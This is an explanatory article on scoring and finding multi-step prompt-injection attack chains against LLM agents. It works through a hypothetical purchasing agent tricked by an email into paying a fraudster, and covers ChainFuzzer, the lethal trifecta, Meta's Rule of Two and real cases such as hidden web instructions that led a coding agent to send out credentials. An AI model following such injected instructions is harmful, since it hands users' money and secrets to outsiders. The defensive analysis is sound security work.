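The purchasing agent's tree has an ordered AND at the top. Suppose staff can also send the agent requests through the company's own system, and the outsider may have stolen a staff member's login. The stolen login would give the outsider an alternative way in.

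- Goal: the outsider receives a payment meant for a supplier (ordered AND)
  - The outsider gets a request for new bank details in front of the agent (OR)
    - The agent follows an instruction in an email (W1)
    - The outsider signs in with a stolen staff account
  - The agent accepts the request as genuine, and the record tool stores the false account number (W2)
  - The payment goes through (AND)
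    - An invoice within the limit is unpaid
    - The payment tool does not check for a recent change of bank details (W3)

Both entries lead to W2 and W3. If the company closed W1, the outsider could still use the stolen account, whereas closing W2 or W3 would stop both attacks. A step that several paths share is called a choke point.

An attack graph is a more general diagram that can have many goals and shows each condition only once. Muñoz-González, Sgandurra and colleagues describe two types in *Exact Inference Techniques for the Analysis of Bayesian Attack Graphs* (2015). In a state-based graph, each node is the state of the whole network after a step of the attack. The number of nodes grows so fast that the method only works for very small networks. A logical graph has separate nodes for conditions and exploits, and its arrows show which conditions each exploit requires and which it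 creates.

The assumption that an attacker never loses an advantage once gained keeps logical graphs manageable. In the purchasing agent, this is true of the false account number, which stays in the record until someone corrects it. It is less true of W1, because if the agent remembers only the current session, the outsider's influence over the agent ends with that session.

*ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) builds logical graphs for applications in which several agents work together. It extends MulVAL, an existing program that derives attack paths from facts and rules. Under one of its rules, an agent counts as vulnerable to prompt injection if it takes user input, runs on a model with a known weakness and lacks an input filter. In the paper's trip-planning example, an attacker injects an instruction for the first agent to favour a certain travel blog. The second agent visits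 the blog and reads hidden text there, and the third sends the traveller to a place the attacker chose.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun draw a similar graph that runs from hostile content to unsafe action. They label each arrow with the attacker's technique and any precondition, and mark where a defence could block the path. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey, defines attack path modelling as representing all feasible routes from a first compromise to a final objective. A tree drawn by hand may fall short of that because it includes only the routes its author thought of, so any others go unscored.

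### From the leaves to a path score

Nagaraja and Bahsi split every path into two stages. The preconditions, P, are the ways an attacker can gain a foothold, and the execution step, V, is the attack that the foothold makes possible. They score the path as follows.

1. For each leaf of the tree, find a published vulnerability that uses a similar technique and needs similar access. Take its CVSS 3.1 exploitability, E, which can be at most 3.89. If several vulnerabilities fit, use the highest value.
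2. At an OR, take the highest E, because the attacker will choose the easiest option. At an AND, take the lowest, because the hardest requirement sets the difficulty.
3. Compare the attack complexity of the alternative preconditions. If more of them are Low than High, set the execution step's complexity to Low. Otherwise, including in a tie, set it to High. Keep the step's other three answers and recalculate its exploitability, now called E(V*).
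4. The exploitability of the path is the lower of E(P) and E(V*).
5. Add the impact of reaching the goal, cap the sum at 10 and round up, as in an ordinary CVSS score.

The path score counts impact only at the goal because the same step can lead to different goals. Hijacking a session is equally hard whether the attacker wants to read records or change them. Leaving impact out of the intermediate steps also avoids counting the same loss several times, which can happen in SARS and AIVSS.

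The paper's toy example has two alternative preconditions. The first has an exploitability of 2.8 and Low complexity, and the second has an exploitability of 1.6 and High complexity. The tie between Low and High makes the execution step's complexity High. Nagaraja and Bahsi assume that E(V*) is then 2.1. The goal is a High loss of confidentiality.

E(P) = max(2.8, 1.6) = 2.8

E(path) = min(2.8, 2.1) = 2.1

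Impact = 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60

Base score = 2.1 + 3.60 = 5.7 (Medium)

The paper misprints the last impact as 0.56, but its equation gives 5.7. It also calls the majority "tie-free" and describes the rule for ties as conservative. That rule sets the complexity to High, which is not cautious for a defender because it makes the attack look harder and lowers the score.

The majority rule causes a more serious problem in the purchasing agent. W1 has an exploitability of 2.84, as does the stolen account if we use Nagaraja and Bahsi's answers for a hijacked user account. W2 and W3 each get 3.89 because an outsider who has completed the earlier links needs no further privileges or user action. With three ordered steps instead of two, the analyst takes the lowest of the three values, 2.84. Adding the impact of 3.60 and rounding up gives 6.5, the same as the entry-link reading of the CVSS rule.

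Suppose the company introduces short-lived login tokens, which raise the attack complexity of the stolen account to High. The two entries are tied, so the complexity of W2 and W3 also becomes High. Their exploitability drops to 2.22 and the path's score to 5.9, yet an outsider who sends an email faces the same obstacles as before. Nagaraja and Bahsi reason that a foothold that is harder to reach usually leaves the attacker in a less favourable position. That may be true on average, but under their OR rule the attacker picks the easiest entry, so the average is irrelevant. Discovering a new, difficult way in could lower the score for the same reason.

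The method keeps the privileges listed for the execution step's published vulnerability, but the agent already holds those privileges and uses them on the outsider's behalf, so they are no longer an obstacle. If the analyst still kept W3's original privileges answer of High, W3's exploitability would be 1.23 even with Low complexity, and the path would score 4.9.

### The healthcare assistant

Nagaraja and Bahsi apply the method to a model of a healthcare assistant that answers questions from patients and clinicians, consults health records and calls outside tools such as translators. They draw a tree for each of three attacker goals.

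| Goal | Branches | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Interfere with medical procedures | Prompt injection, session mismanagement, orchestration errors, model tampering | 7.5 each |
| | Interception of the web session | 5.9 |
| Leak health records | Compromise of a user's session, compromise of the model's session, extraction from the model | 7.5 each |
| Disrupt access to records | Prompt flooding | 6.5 |
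| | Six others, including endless loops between agents and tools | 7.5 each |

In the prompt injection branch of the first goal, for example, an attacker can reach the prompt channel in five ways: by hijacking a user's account (2.84), hijacking a user's machine (3.89), being a malicious user (2.84), stealing a key (2.07) or intercepting the web session (2.22). Under the OR rule, the highest score, 3.89, is used. Four of the five ways have Low complexity, so the injection gets Low complexity and an exploitability of 3.89. Adding 3.60 for a High impact on integrity gives a score of 7.5.

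Thirteen of the fifteen branches score 7.5. Nagaraja and Bahsi explain that they chose attacks that work over a network, usually without privileges or help from a user, and rated one impact High for each goal. They use the scores for ranking and comparison, and rely on the trees to show how paths differ. They also report that threats converge on a few dominant paths and shared choke points. The trees support the claim about choke points, but the scores cannot identify a few dominant paths because thirteen branches are tied.

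The clearest choke point is in the third tree, where all seven branches begin with the same five gaps in the system's controls. Two of these, poor authentication and inputs without a rate limit, each have an exploitability of 3.89. Because an attacker needs only one gap, fixing only one of these two would leave the score unchanged. The company would have to fix both to lower the value for the preconditions to 2.84.

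The paper then adds defences to two branches of the first tree and scores the branches again. Each defence has a cost level from 1 (very low) to 4 (high), which reflects engineering work, infrastructure, daily operation and the burden on users.

| What the defences protect | Prompt injection | Cost levels | Orchestration errors | Cost levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.5 | None | 7.5 | None |
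| The main preconditions | 6.5 | 3 | 6.5 | 2–4 |
| All preconditions | 5.3 | 2–3 | 5.3 | 3–4 |
| The execution step only | 5.9 | 1–3 | 5.3 | 2–4 |
| Both stages | 5.3 | 2–4 | 5.3 | 3–4 |

For prompt injection, defences against the preconditions include multi-factor login and tying sessions to known devices. Defences at the execution step clean up incoming text and separate data from instructions. Defences against orchestration errors, where an attacker interferes with the software that assigns tasks, include signing tasks and keeping a list of permitted tasks.

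In the last row, a person must also approve high-impact actions that follow from a prompt. This control has a cost level of 4 but does not lower the prompt injection score below 5.3, because the hardened preconditions already limit the path. Nagaraja and Bahsi count this result as an advantage of the method, since a company can use it to avoid paying twice for the same reduction. They still see a safety benefit in the approval step that the score does not include. Logging and alerts do not affect the score either, because they do not make an individual exploit harder.

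Nagaraja and Bahsi ask which combination of controls gives the largest reduction per unit of cost, but this can't be worked out from their cost figures, which are levels for individual controls with no total. Protecting one precondition against prompt injection has a cost level of 3, while protecting all five, with the same control among others, has a range of 2 to 3. The reductions are assumptions. For example, Nagaraja and Bahsi decided that cleaning up text would raise attack complexity to High, and did not test whether fewer attacks succeeded.

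### Choosing a comparable vulnerability

The method depends most on the first step, in which the analyst finds a published vulnerability that resembles each leaf. Vulnerability databases contain many cases of stolen sessions and missing login checks, but far fewer of a model misjudging a request. If nothing matches, Nagaraja and Bahsi adapt the answers from a vulnerability with a similar attack surface and preconditions, and record their reasons.

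Prompt flooding shows how much can depend on this judgement. The vulnerability the researchers chose for it had no official version 3.1 score, so they wrote the vector themselves. That vector gives an exploitability of 2.84, which accounts for the whole difference between prompt flooding's score of 6.5 and the 7.5 of the other six disruption branches.

W2 would also need an analogy. An analyst could compare it to a web form that changes records without a login (3.89), a form that any logged-in user can misuse (2.84), or a signature check that a forger can defeat only under special conditions (2.22). Taking the lowest value along the path would give 6.5, 6.5 and 5.9. Because W1 has Low complexity, the majority rule then changes the signature check's complexity from High to Low, and all three comparisons give 6.5. They agree only because the method has discarded the one metric that could record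 how hard the model is to fool.

Analysts are instructed to use the highest value when several vulnerabilities fit, so each extra candidate can raise the score but not lower it. Two equally competent analysts could therefore get different scores because one searched for longer.

Even a perfect match would not show how often the attack works. Nagaraja and Bahsi use exploitability to estimate likelihood, but CVSS answers describe what an attack requires. A CVSS vector would not show the gap between cheaper and flagship models in the benchmark that Mellafe Zuvic reported. Nagaraja and Bahsi also acknowledge that CVSS 3.1 cannot directly represent some behaviour of language model services, so different attacks get similar values.

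### Bayesian attack graphs

A Bayesian attack graph replaces the CVSS values with probabilities. Each node is a condition that is either true or false, such as "the false account number is in the record". A table gives the chance that it becomes true for every combination of the conditions leading to it. Poolsappasit, Dewri and Ray, in *Dynamic Security Risk Management Using Bayesian Attack Graphs*, fill these tables with two rules. Once the preconditions are in place, and if the exploits leading to a node succeed with chances p₁ to pₙ, then

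AND: p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

OR: 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

The OR rule subtracts the chance that every route fails from 1. *Measuring Network Security Using Dynamic Bayesian Network* (Frigault, Wang and colleagues, 2008) gives an example with two alternative entries, each with a 0.3 chance of success, and a final exploit with a 0.4 chance of success once either entry is open. The chance that at least one entry works is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.51, so the attacker's chance of reaching the goal is 0.51 × 0.4 = 0.204. Nagaraja and Bahsi's rule would give two equally easy entries the same value as one.

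For the purchasing agent, suppose that the chances for W1, W2 and W3 are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8. These figures are illustrative, not measured, and apply to one hostile email. The 0.8 covers both the chance that an invoice is due and the chance that the agent makes the payment. The chance of the theft is

P(theft) = P(W1) × P(W2 given W1) × P(W3 given W1 and W2).

This formula is always true. If the links are independent, success at one doesn't change the chance of success at the next, so the company can use the separate rates:

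0.3 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.12.

The stolen account raises this figure. If the outsider has a 0.05 chance of holding a working login, and the two ways in are independent, the chance of getting in becomes 1 − 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.335 and the chance of theft becomes 0.134. The analyst could also give W2 a higher chance when the request comes from a staff account, because the request would look more genuine.

Muñoz-González and colleagues computed exact probabilities for graphs with hundreds of nodes, so the calculation can handle large systems. Finding the input probabilities is harder. Frigault and colleagues divide each CVSS base score by 10 and use the result as the chance that the exploit succeeds once its preconditions hold. But a base score also reflects how much damage the exploit would do. If W3 had a Low impact on integrity instead of a High one, its score would fall from 4.4 to 2.2 and its estimated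 chance of success from 0.44 to 0.22, although the attack would be no harder.

Muñoz-González and colleagues prefer the exploitability sub-score, and say that researchers use CVSS as a stand-in because they lack better indicators. Their example divides the sub-score by 10 and lowers any result of 1.0 to 0.95, since no exploit is certain to work. With CVSS 3.1, this division would give even the easiest attack a success probability of only 0.39, because the sub-score has a maximum of 3.89. An analyst would have to choose a new conversion without guidance from CVSS.

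### When one model makes every decision

The figure of 0.12 depends on the links being independent. In the purchasing agent, following the injected instruction could make the next step almost certain, because a model that has accepted the email as part of its task may no longer question whether the request is genuine. If the chance of W2 after W1 is 0.95 and the chance of W3 stays at 0.8, the result is

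0.3 × 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.228,

nearly twice as high. For the invoice of 8,400 euros, the expected loss per email rises from 1,008 to about 1,915 euros. The 0.95 does not contradict the separate rate of 0.5. Both can be true if the model accepts about 31 per cent of the requests in emails whose instructions it would not have followed.

If the company knows only the three separate rates, it can't calculate the chance of theft, which could be anywhere from 0 to 0.3. Suppose it tests each link separately on the same 100 emails, and W1 succeeds on 30, W2 on 50 and W3 on 80. W2 and W3 might both succeed on all 30 of the emails where W1 does, which would make the chance 0.3. Or W1 and W2 might succeed on entirely different emails, which would make it 0.

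Testing two links together narrows the range. Suppose the company finds that 28.5 per cent of emails get through both W1 and W2, matching 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.285. If W3 has a separately measured rate of 0.8, the chance of theft must lie between 0.085 and 0.285.

Network security research has long recognised this problem. Wang, Islam and colleagues proposed an early method for calculating the likelihood of multi-step attacks. Frigault and colleagues, including three of the same researchers, pointed out that this method treats exploits as independent unless the attack graph connects them, which is "not always true". For example, an attacker who has exploited a vulnerability once may find it easier to exploit again, even on a different machine. Cheng (2011), in *A Multi-Faceted Approach to Network Security Metric through Combining CVSS Base Scores*, also criticises how existing methods treat dependence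 between vulnerabilities.

Muñoz-González and colleagues explicitly assume that exploiting a vulnerability in one place does not change the chance of exploiting a similar one elsewhere. That may be a reasonable simplification for two servers running different software. But in an agent, the same model decides whether to follow the email, whether the request is genuine and whether to pay. It bases these decisions on the same text, which by the second decision also includes its response to the first. A blind spot that affects one decision may well affect the others.

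Links can be dependent even if success at one has no effect on the next. Suppose half of the hostile emails are skilful forgeries and half are crude. The model follows 60 per cent of the skilful ones and none of the crude ones, an average of 0.3. It judges 90 per cent of the skilful requests genuine and 10 per cent of the crude ones, an average of 0.5. Within each group the two decisions are independent, but 27 per cent of all emails pass both decisions, compared with the 15 per cent predicted by multiplying the averages. With W3 at 0.8, the chance of theft is 0.216. A Bayesian graph can represent this by adding the quality of the forgery as a node that affects both W1 and W2, but someone still has to estimate the four rates.

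Dependence can also make the attack less likely to succeed. An email that orders the agent to ignore its rules might capture the model's attention but not look genuine. Emails that pass W1 would then tend to fail W2, and the true figure would be below 0.12.

Gandhi and colleagues' scoring method has this difficulty. Their database of attack success rates held 44 records when they wrote the paper, drawn from three earlier papers and their own attacks. Their program multiplies the risk scores along a path and takes the highest where there are alternatives. In both of their test applications, every agent runs on GPT-4o-mini, so an attack has to succeed against the same model at each step, even though the graph shows separate agents. Also, most papers that introduce such attacks test a model on its own, so a published rate may not apply to an agent that has just received a manipulated message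 from another agent.

### Three ways to combine the links

The CVSS chaining rule, the hardest-link rule and multiplication can give very different results after the same change. The table starts with the purchasing agent and no stolen account. It uses the entry-link reading of the CVSS rule, and its multiplication column assumes the links are independent.

| Situation | CVSS chaining rule | Hardest link | Multiplication |
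|---|---|---|---|
| The original chain | 6.5 | 6.5 | 0.12 |
| A new control makes W2 harder, and its chance falls to 0.1 | 6.5 | 5.9 | 0.024 |
| Another control makes W3 harder too, and its chance falls to 0.2 | 6.5 | 5.9 | 0.006 |
| The original chain with three more links like W2 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 0.015 |

The entry-link reading assumes that an attacker who gets past the first link can complete the rest. It is a reasonable warning if the later links offer little resistance, as when a tool accepts whatever the model sends, but it is misleading if the main protection is in a later link.

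Scoring a chain by its hardest link assumes that the other links add no difficulty. The first two methods agree on the original chain because W1 is both the entry and the hardest link. With the illustrative chances, the rule gives 0.3, the highest value that the separate rates allow, so it is a cautious upper limit if the rates are right. It is misleading when a chain has many moderately difficult links, because six links that each fail half the time get the same value as one. It also does not count the second control in the table, although an attacker would have to defeat both controls.

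Multiplying the success rates of the links takes every link into account, and gives the exact chance that the whole attack succeeds if each rate is measured after the earlier links have succeeded. If the rates are measured separately, multiplying them can make a long chain look much safer than it is. A company that ranked its attack paths this way might put a six-link attack near the bottom of its list, even though one persuasive email could lead the model to complete all six links.

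The choice between scoring rules matters most when a company adds layers of defence. Suppose it screens emails with two filters, each of which misses one hostile email in ten. Multiplying the miss rates gives one in a hundred getting past both, while the hardest-link rule gives one in ten. The first estimate may be close if the filters work in unrelated ways. But if both use the same model with similar instructions, they may miss the same emails, and the second filter would then add almost nothing.

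## Finding which weaknesses can combine

A company can score a chain only after someone has found it. Finding the chain looks easy for the purchasing agent, which has three tools, for mail, supplier records and payments. If the agent uses each tool once, there are six possible orders. The theft happens in only one of them, when the agent reads the email, edits the record and then pays.

The number of orders grows quickly as a company adds tools. If an agent has n tools and uses k of them without repeating any, the number of possible sequences is

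n × (n − 1) × … × (n − k + 1).

| Tools | Ordered pairs | Ordered triples | Ordered sequences of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 20 | 380 | 6,840 | 116,280 |
| 50 | 2,450 | 117,600 | 5,527,200 |

Each sequence of tool calls also allows many possible attacks, because the harm depends on the inputs. Changing a supplier's telephone number is usually harmless, but using the same tool to change the account number may not be. Invariant Labs (2025), the research division of the security company Snyk, argues that a review must consider every combination of tools, because the agent could use any of them while it runs. Twenty tools form more than a million combinations, even if order is ignored.

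Nobody can test every sequence of tools, but most sequences can't be used for an attack. For example, a currency converter can't use the minutes of a meeting, so a chain that depends on passing the minutes to the converter would fail. The practical problem is to discard such sequences without also discarding the dangerous ones.

### Following data from source to sink

Security engineers have long used source-to-sink analysis to find injection flaws in ordinary software. A source is where untrusted data enters, and a sink is an action that could do damage if an attacker controlled its inputs. The analyst marks both, follows the data from source to sink, and flags every route that lacks an adequate check.

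In the purchasing agent, the source is the outsider's email and the sink is the payment. The false account number gets from the email to the payment through the supplier record.

An analyst can easily overlook the stored record. The agent's call to the payment tool might contain only the supplier's name and an invoice number, and the tool would then look up the account. An analyst who followed only the values passed directly between calls would find nothing from the outsider in the payment call. A complete analysis has to treat files, databases and the agent's memory as places where untrusted data can stay, possibly for weeks, before it is used.

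The path from source to sink is also harder to trace in an agent, because the model can copy anything it has read into any later tool call. An analysis that counted every such possibility would connect every source to every sink and flag almost everything, so a useful method needs some way to judge which connections are plausible.

### How ChainFuzzer finds and confirms chains

*ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) uses four steps to automate the search for weaknesses that can combine in agents whose tools have readable source code. Fuzzing means running a program on many varied inputs to see which ones cause trouble.

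1. **Find the sinks.** ChainFuzzer looks in each tool's code for functions that run system commands, execute code, make web requests, query a database or fill in a template. A tool counts as a sink only if its inputs can affect what goes into the risky function. A tool that always runs the same fixed command doesn't count.
2. **Work backwards.** Starting from each sink, the program looks for tools that could supply its inputs. It connects two tools if one returns something the other accepts, such as a web address, or if one saves data that the other can later read or run. These rules produce too many chains, so a language model removes those that no agent would plausibly follow in a real task.
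3. **Make the agent run the chain.** A language model writes a request that asks the agent to use the tools in order. If the agent skips a step or passes on the wrong value, ChainFuzzer compares the log with the intended chain and revises the request. It accepts a request once the agent has completed the chain five times in a row.
4. **Confirm the effect.** ChainFuzzer places a harmful test input either in the user's request or in outside content that a tool reads. If the model refuses it, the program tries altered versions. A finding needs evidence at the sink. For system commands, the test input must have influenced what reached the risky function. For database queries, ChainFuzzer must also observe an effect, such as extra rows in the result.

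Wu and colleagues tested 20 popular open-source agent applications, all running on GPT-5.1.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Tools in the 20 applications | 998 |
| Tools that count as sinks | 199 |
| Candidate chains | 2,388 |
| Requests that made the agent complete its chain reliably | 2,213 |
| Confirmed vulnerabilities | 365 |
| Confirmed vulnerabilities that need more than one tool | 302 |

Nineteen of the 20 applications had at least one confirmed vulnerability. The whole run took 68 hours.

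The first two steps greatly narrow the search. The average application had about 50 tools, which allow about 254 million ordered sequences of five different tools, but it had only 119 candidate chains. Sequences of five are a fair comparison because the 200 chains that the researchers checked by hand contained 740 links, or nearly four each, so a typical chain has almost five tools.

Of the 200 chains, 183 were correct at every link. This check shows that most of the extracted chains were real, but it doesn't measure how many real chains ChainFuzzer missed. The plausibility filter probably removes some, because it tests whether an agent would follow the sequence in a realistic task, and hostile text can push an agent into a sequence that no sensible user would request.

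Single-tool testing would have missed most of the findings. With chain extraction switched off, ChainFuzzer found only 63 vulnerabilities, covering three of the five types of sink. The 63 is an estimate of what older single-tool testers would find, because Wu and colleagues did not run those testers on these applications.

The 365 findings outnumber the sink tools, so some tools must appear in several findings, and one repair at such a tool might resolve all of its findings. In 225 cases the harmful input came from the user, which matters for a public service whose users may be hostile. In the other 140 it came from outside content, like the email in the purchasing example, but the user's request still led the agent through the chain step by step. A confirmed finding therefore shows that the chain can work but doesn't measure how often it would work in normal use.

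ChainFuzzer would probably miss the purchasing theft, because its list of sinks doesn't include payments. The payment tool may send a web request, but to a fixed address that the outsider can't influence. ChainFuzzer might mark the record tool as a sink because it writes to a database, then test whether an input could change the query, but a well-formed account number changes only the data. To find the theft, the company would have to add payments to the list and define what counts as evidence of harm, such as money sent to an account number that first appeared in an email.

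One repair that Wu and colleagues recommend is labelling values that come from untrusted content and blocking any call that would pass such a value to a sensitive action. If the false account number kept its label in the supplier record, the payment tool could reject it until someone had checked it.

### Rules that count capabilities

Some security researchers skip the tracing and look only at what the agent can do. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) argues that an attacker can easily steal data from an agent that has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally, and warns against giving one agent all three.

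A single connector can give an attacker every capability needed to steal data. GitHub's official connector let an agent read private code and public issue reports, which anyone can write. It also let the agent create pull requests, which are proposed code changes, where an attacker could collect the private data. In another case, described in Willison's *21 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, the security company PromptArmor hid instructions in tiny type on a web page. Google's Antigravity coding tool read the page, gathered credentials and code from the user's workspace, and used a separate browser agent to send them to a malicious site.

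The purchasing agent reads outsiders' emails and holds suppliers' bank details. If it can also reply to emails, it has all three capabilities, and the trifecta rule flags it. But the danger the rule describes is an outsider asking for another supplier's details. The company could pass the test by removing the agent's ability to send messages, and the payment theft would still work. Willison (2025) acknowledges in *Prompt injection*, a series of posts, that the trifecta covers only data theft.

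Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) has a wider third condition. Within a session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should be supervised, through human approval or another reliable form of validation. Meta based the rule partly on the trifecta and partly on a 2019 guideline for Google's Chromium browser, which Willison (2025) quotes in *Chromium Docs*. That guideline allows code to combine at most two of three things: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

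The purchasing agent has all three of Meta's properties even if it can't send messages, because editing a record and paying an invoice both change state. Meta's closest example is a travel assistant that searches the web and holds a user's private information. Meta would have a person confirm every reservation or deposit. The purchasing company could require the same confirmation for payments, or let the agent read emails only from trusted senders. The second option is weaker than it sounds, because the outsider is pretending to be a trusted supplier.

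Whether a combination is dangerous can depend on what counts as sensitive. Meta's original diagram marked the combination of A and C as "safe". Willison objected that untrusted input can do harm whenever it can trigger a change, even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers any system that matters to the user's security. Meta then changed the label to "lower risk".

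Suppose the company splits the agent's work into two sessions. The first reads emails and updates supplier records. The company regards these records as an ordinary address book, so the session has only A and C. The second reads the records and makes payments, so it has only B and C. Both sessions appear to pass, but the false account number still reaches the second session through the records. To catch this, the company would have to treat the records as sensitive in the first session or as untrusted input in the second.

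Invariant Labs calls a dangerous combination of individually harmless tools a toxic flow. Its method graphs the sequences in which an agent could use its tools, then labels each tool by how trustworthy and sensitive its data is and whether it could send data out. The method can also use records of what the agent does in operation. Snyk's *Unmasking the Toxic Flow Analysis* (2025) describes a final step that identifies and scores toxic flows, but gives no formula for the score.

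Invariant Labs' *Issue Code Reference*, which lists the warnings from the group's scanner, defines two kinds of toxic flow. A data leak flow has the same three ingredients as the trifecta. A destructive flow needs only a tool that reads untrusted content and a tool that can do irreversible damage, and the reference lists sending money as an example. That definition fits the purchasing agent well, but it leaves out the edit to the supplier record, so the warning would not help anyone find W2.

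The three approaches give different answers if the company changes the agent.

| Version of the purchasing agent | Trifecta | Rule of Two | Destructive flow | Theft possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, able to reply to emails | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged | Yes |
| Cannot send messages | Passes | Flagged | Flagged | Yes |
| Original, but staff check every changed account before payment | Flagged | Arguable | Flagged | No |
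| Original, but staff make the payments | Flagged | Flagged | Passes | Yes |

In the last version, the only change the agent makes is an edit that staff can undo, so it has no destructive tool. The theft still succeeds if staff trust the record and pay the account listed in it. The Rule of Two comes closest to the right answers if the company counts the staff check in the third version as reliable validation. None of the rules identifies the links, so an analyst still has to trace the path to know what to repair.

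The consultancy Thoughtworks placed toxic flow analysis in the "Assess" category of its guide to new technology in November 2025 (*Toxic flow analysis for AI*, 2025) and kept it there in April 2026. In the later edition, Thoughtworks strongly encourages teams to use the method and reports similar dangers in agent skills.

### A yes-or-no answer or a score

A developer can apply a capability rule before building anything, without estimating a probability or choosing a CVSS vector. Partial defences also change the rule's result less than they change a severity score. If the purchasing company installed a filter that caught many hostile emails, an assessor could lower W2's AIVSS score from High to Medium, but under the Rule of Two the agent would still process untrustworthy input and still need supervision.

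The case for this strictness is that attackers can keep trying. Willison considers a filter that stops 95 per cent of attacks a failure by the standards of web security. If each hostile email had an independent 5 per cent chance of getting through, an outsider who sent 20 would have a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one through. Attackers can also learn from their failures. Willison reports a test of 12 published defences, most of which had originally claimed to stop nearly all attacks. Researchers who adapted their attacks to each defence got past most of the 12 defences more than 90 per cent of the time.

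Many useful agents, including the purchasing agent, fail the rule. Meta concedes that some agents people want will not fit it, such as those that work in the background, where human approval would be disruptive or ineffective. Approval is also a weak safeguard if people give it without checking carefully. An employee who approves 50 payments a day, each with a real supplier's name and a real invoice number, may not notice that one has a changed account.

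A yes-or-no rule also cannot rank the failures. A company with 40 flagged agents needs some estimate of likelihood and loss to decide which to repair first. The rule is better suited to deciding, before that, whether an agent may run without supervision at all. A low risk score should not overturn that decision, because the score may rest on guesses about how often the model will resist an attack.

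### What an inventory has to record

All of these methods depend on an accurate list of what the agent can read and do. Software companies already publish bills of materials, which list the components in a product. *AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) proposes a similar document for an agent's powers. It has ten groups of fields, and the following five matter most for finding chains.

| Field group | What it records | Possible entry for the purchasing agent |
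|---|---|---|
| Tools | Source, description, permissions, side effects and level of risk | The record tool can overwrite bank details, and the payment tool can send up to 10,000 euros at a time |
| Memory and data | Data sources, sensitivity and how long data remains | Emails come from outsiders, and supplier records last between sessions |
| Prompts and policy | Fingerprints of prompts, trusted boundaries and defences against injection | W2 is a sentence in the prompt |
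| Autonomy and authority | Level of autonomy, approval requirements and emergency stop | Payments within the limit need no approval |
| Links between agents | Delegation, shared memory and trust | None |

The other groups cover the agent's identity, its model, the software that runs it, its logs and the origin of the inventory. The document also records how much each credential allows. A list of logins would not be enough because, as OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) explains, a valid credential can give access to a system without establishing which actions are authorised.

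The inventory would list the purchasing agent's record tool and payment tool, but none of its ten groups is for data that passes between tools. An analyst would have to work out that the payment tool reads the field that the record tool writes. The inventory could also miss W3, because W3 is a missing check and a list of permissions can easily leave that out. The company should add what each tool reads and writes, and which values it verifies before acting.

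Dutta and Moharir filled in the document for 13 open-source agents and compared it with existing bills of materials on 52 risk scenarios in 14 categories. Their document contained the fields needed to notice every applicable category of risk, while a software bill of materials covered 10.5 per cent and one for AI models covered 20.9 per cent. The researchers chose both the fields and the risks, so their document's full coverage was nearly guaranteed. The comparison still shows that a list of software packages contains little information about what an agent can do.

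Dutta and Moharir also made 33 changes to the 13 documents, such as adding a tool, removing an approval step or switching off logging. Their comparison program detected every change and identified its type correctly. They acknowledge that this tests only changes that appear in the document. The program would not detect a connector that a developer adds without updating the inventory.

The document also supports a risk score, which the researchers recommend only for deciding what to review first. Seven of the 13 agents combined high autonomy with high-risk tools. A second formula with different weights ranked the agents in a broadly similar order (correlation 0.73), but gave the same label, such as Moderate or High, in only 46 per cent of cases.

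### When a new tool completes the chain

Dutta and Moharir use "authority drift" to mean changes in what an agent can do or is permitted to do. These changes can occur even when the model, code and list of software components appear unchanged.

A hypothetical earlier version of the purchasing agent reads emails and pays invoices, while staff maintain the supplier records. W1 and W3 are already present, but an email can't change a bank account. The company then connects the record tool so that the agent can correct postal addresses, but the tool also accepts bank details. The outsider now has a complete path to the money, even though the mail reader, the payment tool, the model and the separate CVSS scores of W1 and W3 haven't changed.

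The capability rules would give no new warning. The earlier version already read untrusted emails and sent money, so the Rule of Two and the destructive flow test would have flagged it from the start. Comparing the inventories would reveal the new tool, and a source-to-sink analysis would reveal the new path. If the company had connected the payment tool last, the destructive flow warning would have appeared then.

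After adding a tool, the company needs to recheck only the sequences that include it, if nothing else has changed. This is still a lot of work, because a twenty-first tool adds 40 ordered pairs, 1,140 ordered triples and 27,360 ordered sequences of four. Many agents now use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that makes it very easy to connect new tools. Willison warns that the protocol encourages users to mix tools from different sources, and that the vendors can't protect them from the resulting combinations. Meta suggests that tools could declare which of its three properties they bring, so that the software could block a call or ask for approval when a combination breaks the rule.

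A tool can also change after the company has approved it. Invariant Labs' scanner warns users when a tool's description changes, in case someone has replaced a harmless tool with a malicious one. AgentRiskBOM stores a fingerprint of each description for a similar purpose.

Some changes happen outside the agent. Suppose the company opens a website where suppliers can update their own bank details, and an outsider steals a supplier's password and uses it to change that supplier's details. The supplier record now contains the outsider's data, and the payment tool still treats it as reliable. The agent has no new tool, and its inventory stays the same unless someone corrects the entry listing who can write to the records.

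## Scoring a sequence of actions while the agent runs

All the scores so far rate an agent's design. An analyst works out what an attacker could do with the agent's tools, and the score stays valid until someone changes the agent. A running score rates the calls an agent makes during one run, so that software can stop the agent before its next call goes through. *STARS* (2026), which scores agents' skills, separates what a skill can do in general from how dangerous one use of it looks, given the user's request and the run so far. For example, a payment by the purchasing agent looks more suspicious just after an email has changed the supplier's account number, even though the payment tool itself hasn't changed.

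### A limit on each call and a limit on the run

Suppose software scores every call from 0 to 1 and blocks any call above 0.6. Reading the outsider's email scores 0.25, changing the bank details scores 0.28, and making the payment scores 0.55, so all three calls pass and the outsider gets the money.

One way to accumulate the scores is

Run score = 1 − (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − sₙ).

For the theft, this gives 1 − 0.75 × 0.72 × 0.45 = 0.76. If the limit of 0.6 applies to the combined score for the run, the software lets the agent change the record, which brings the score to 0.46, but blocks the payment.

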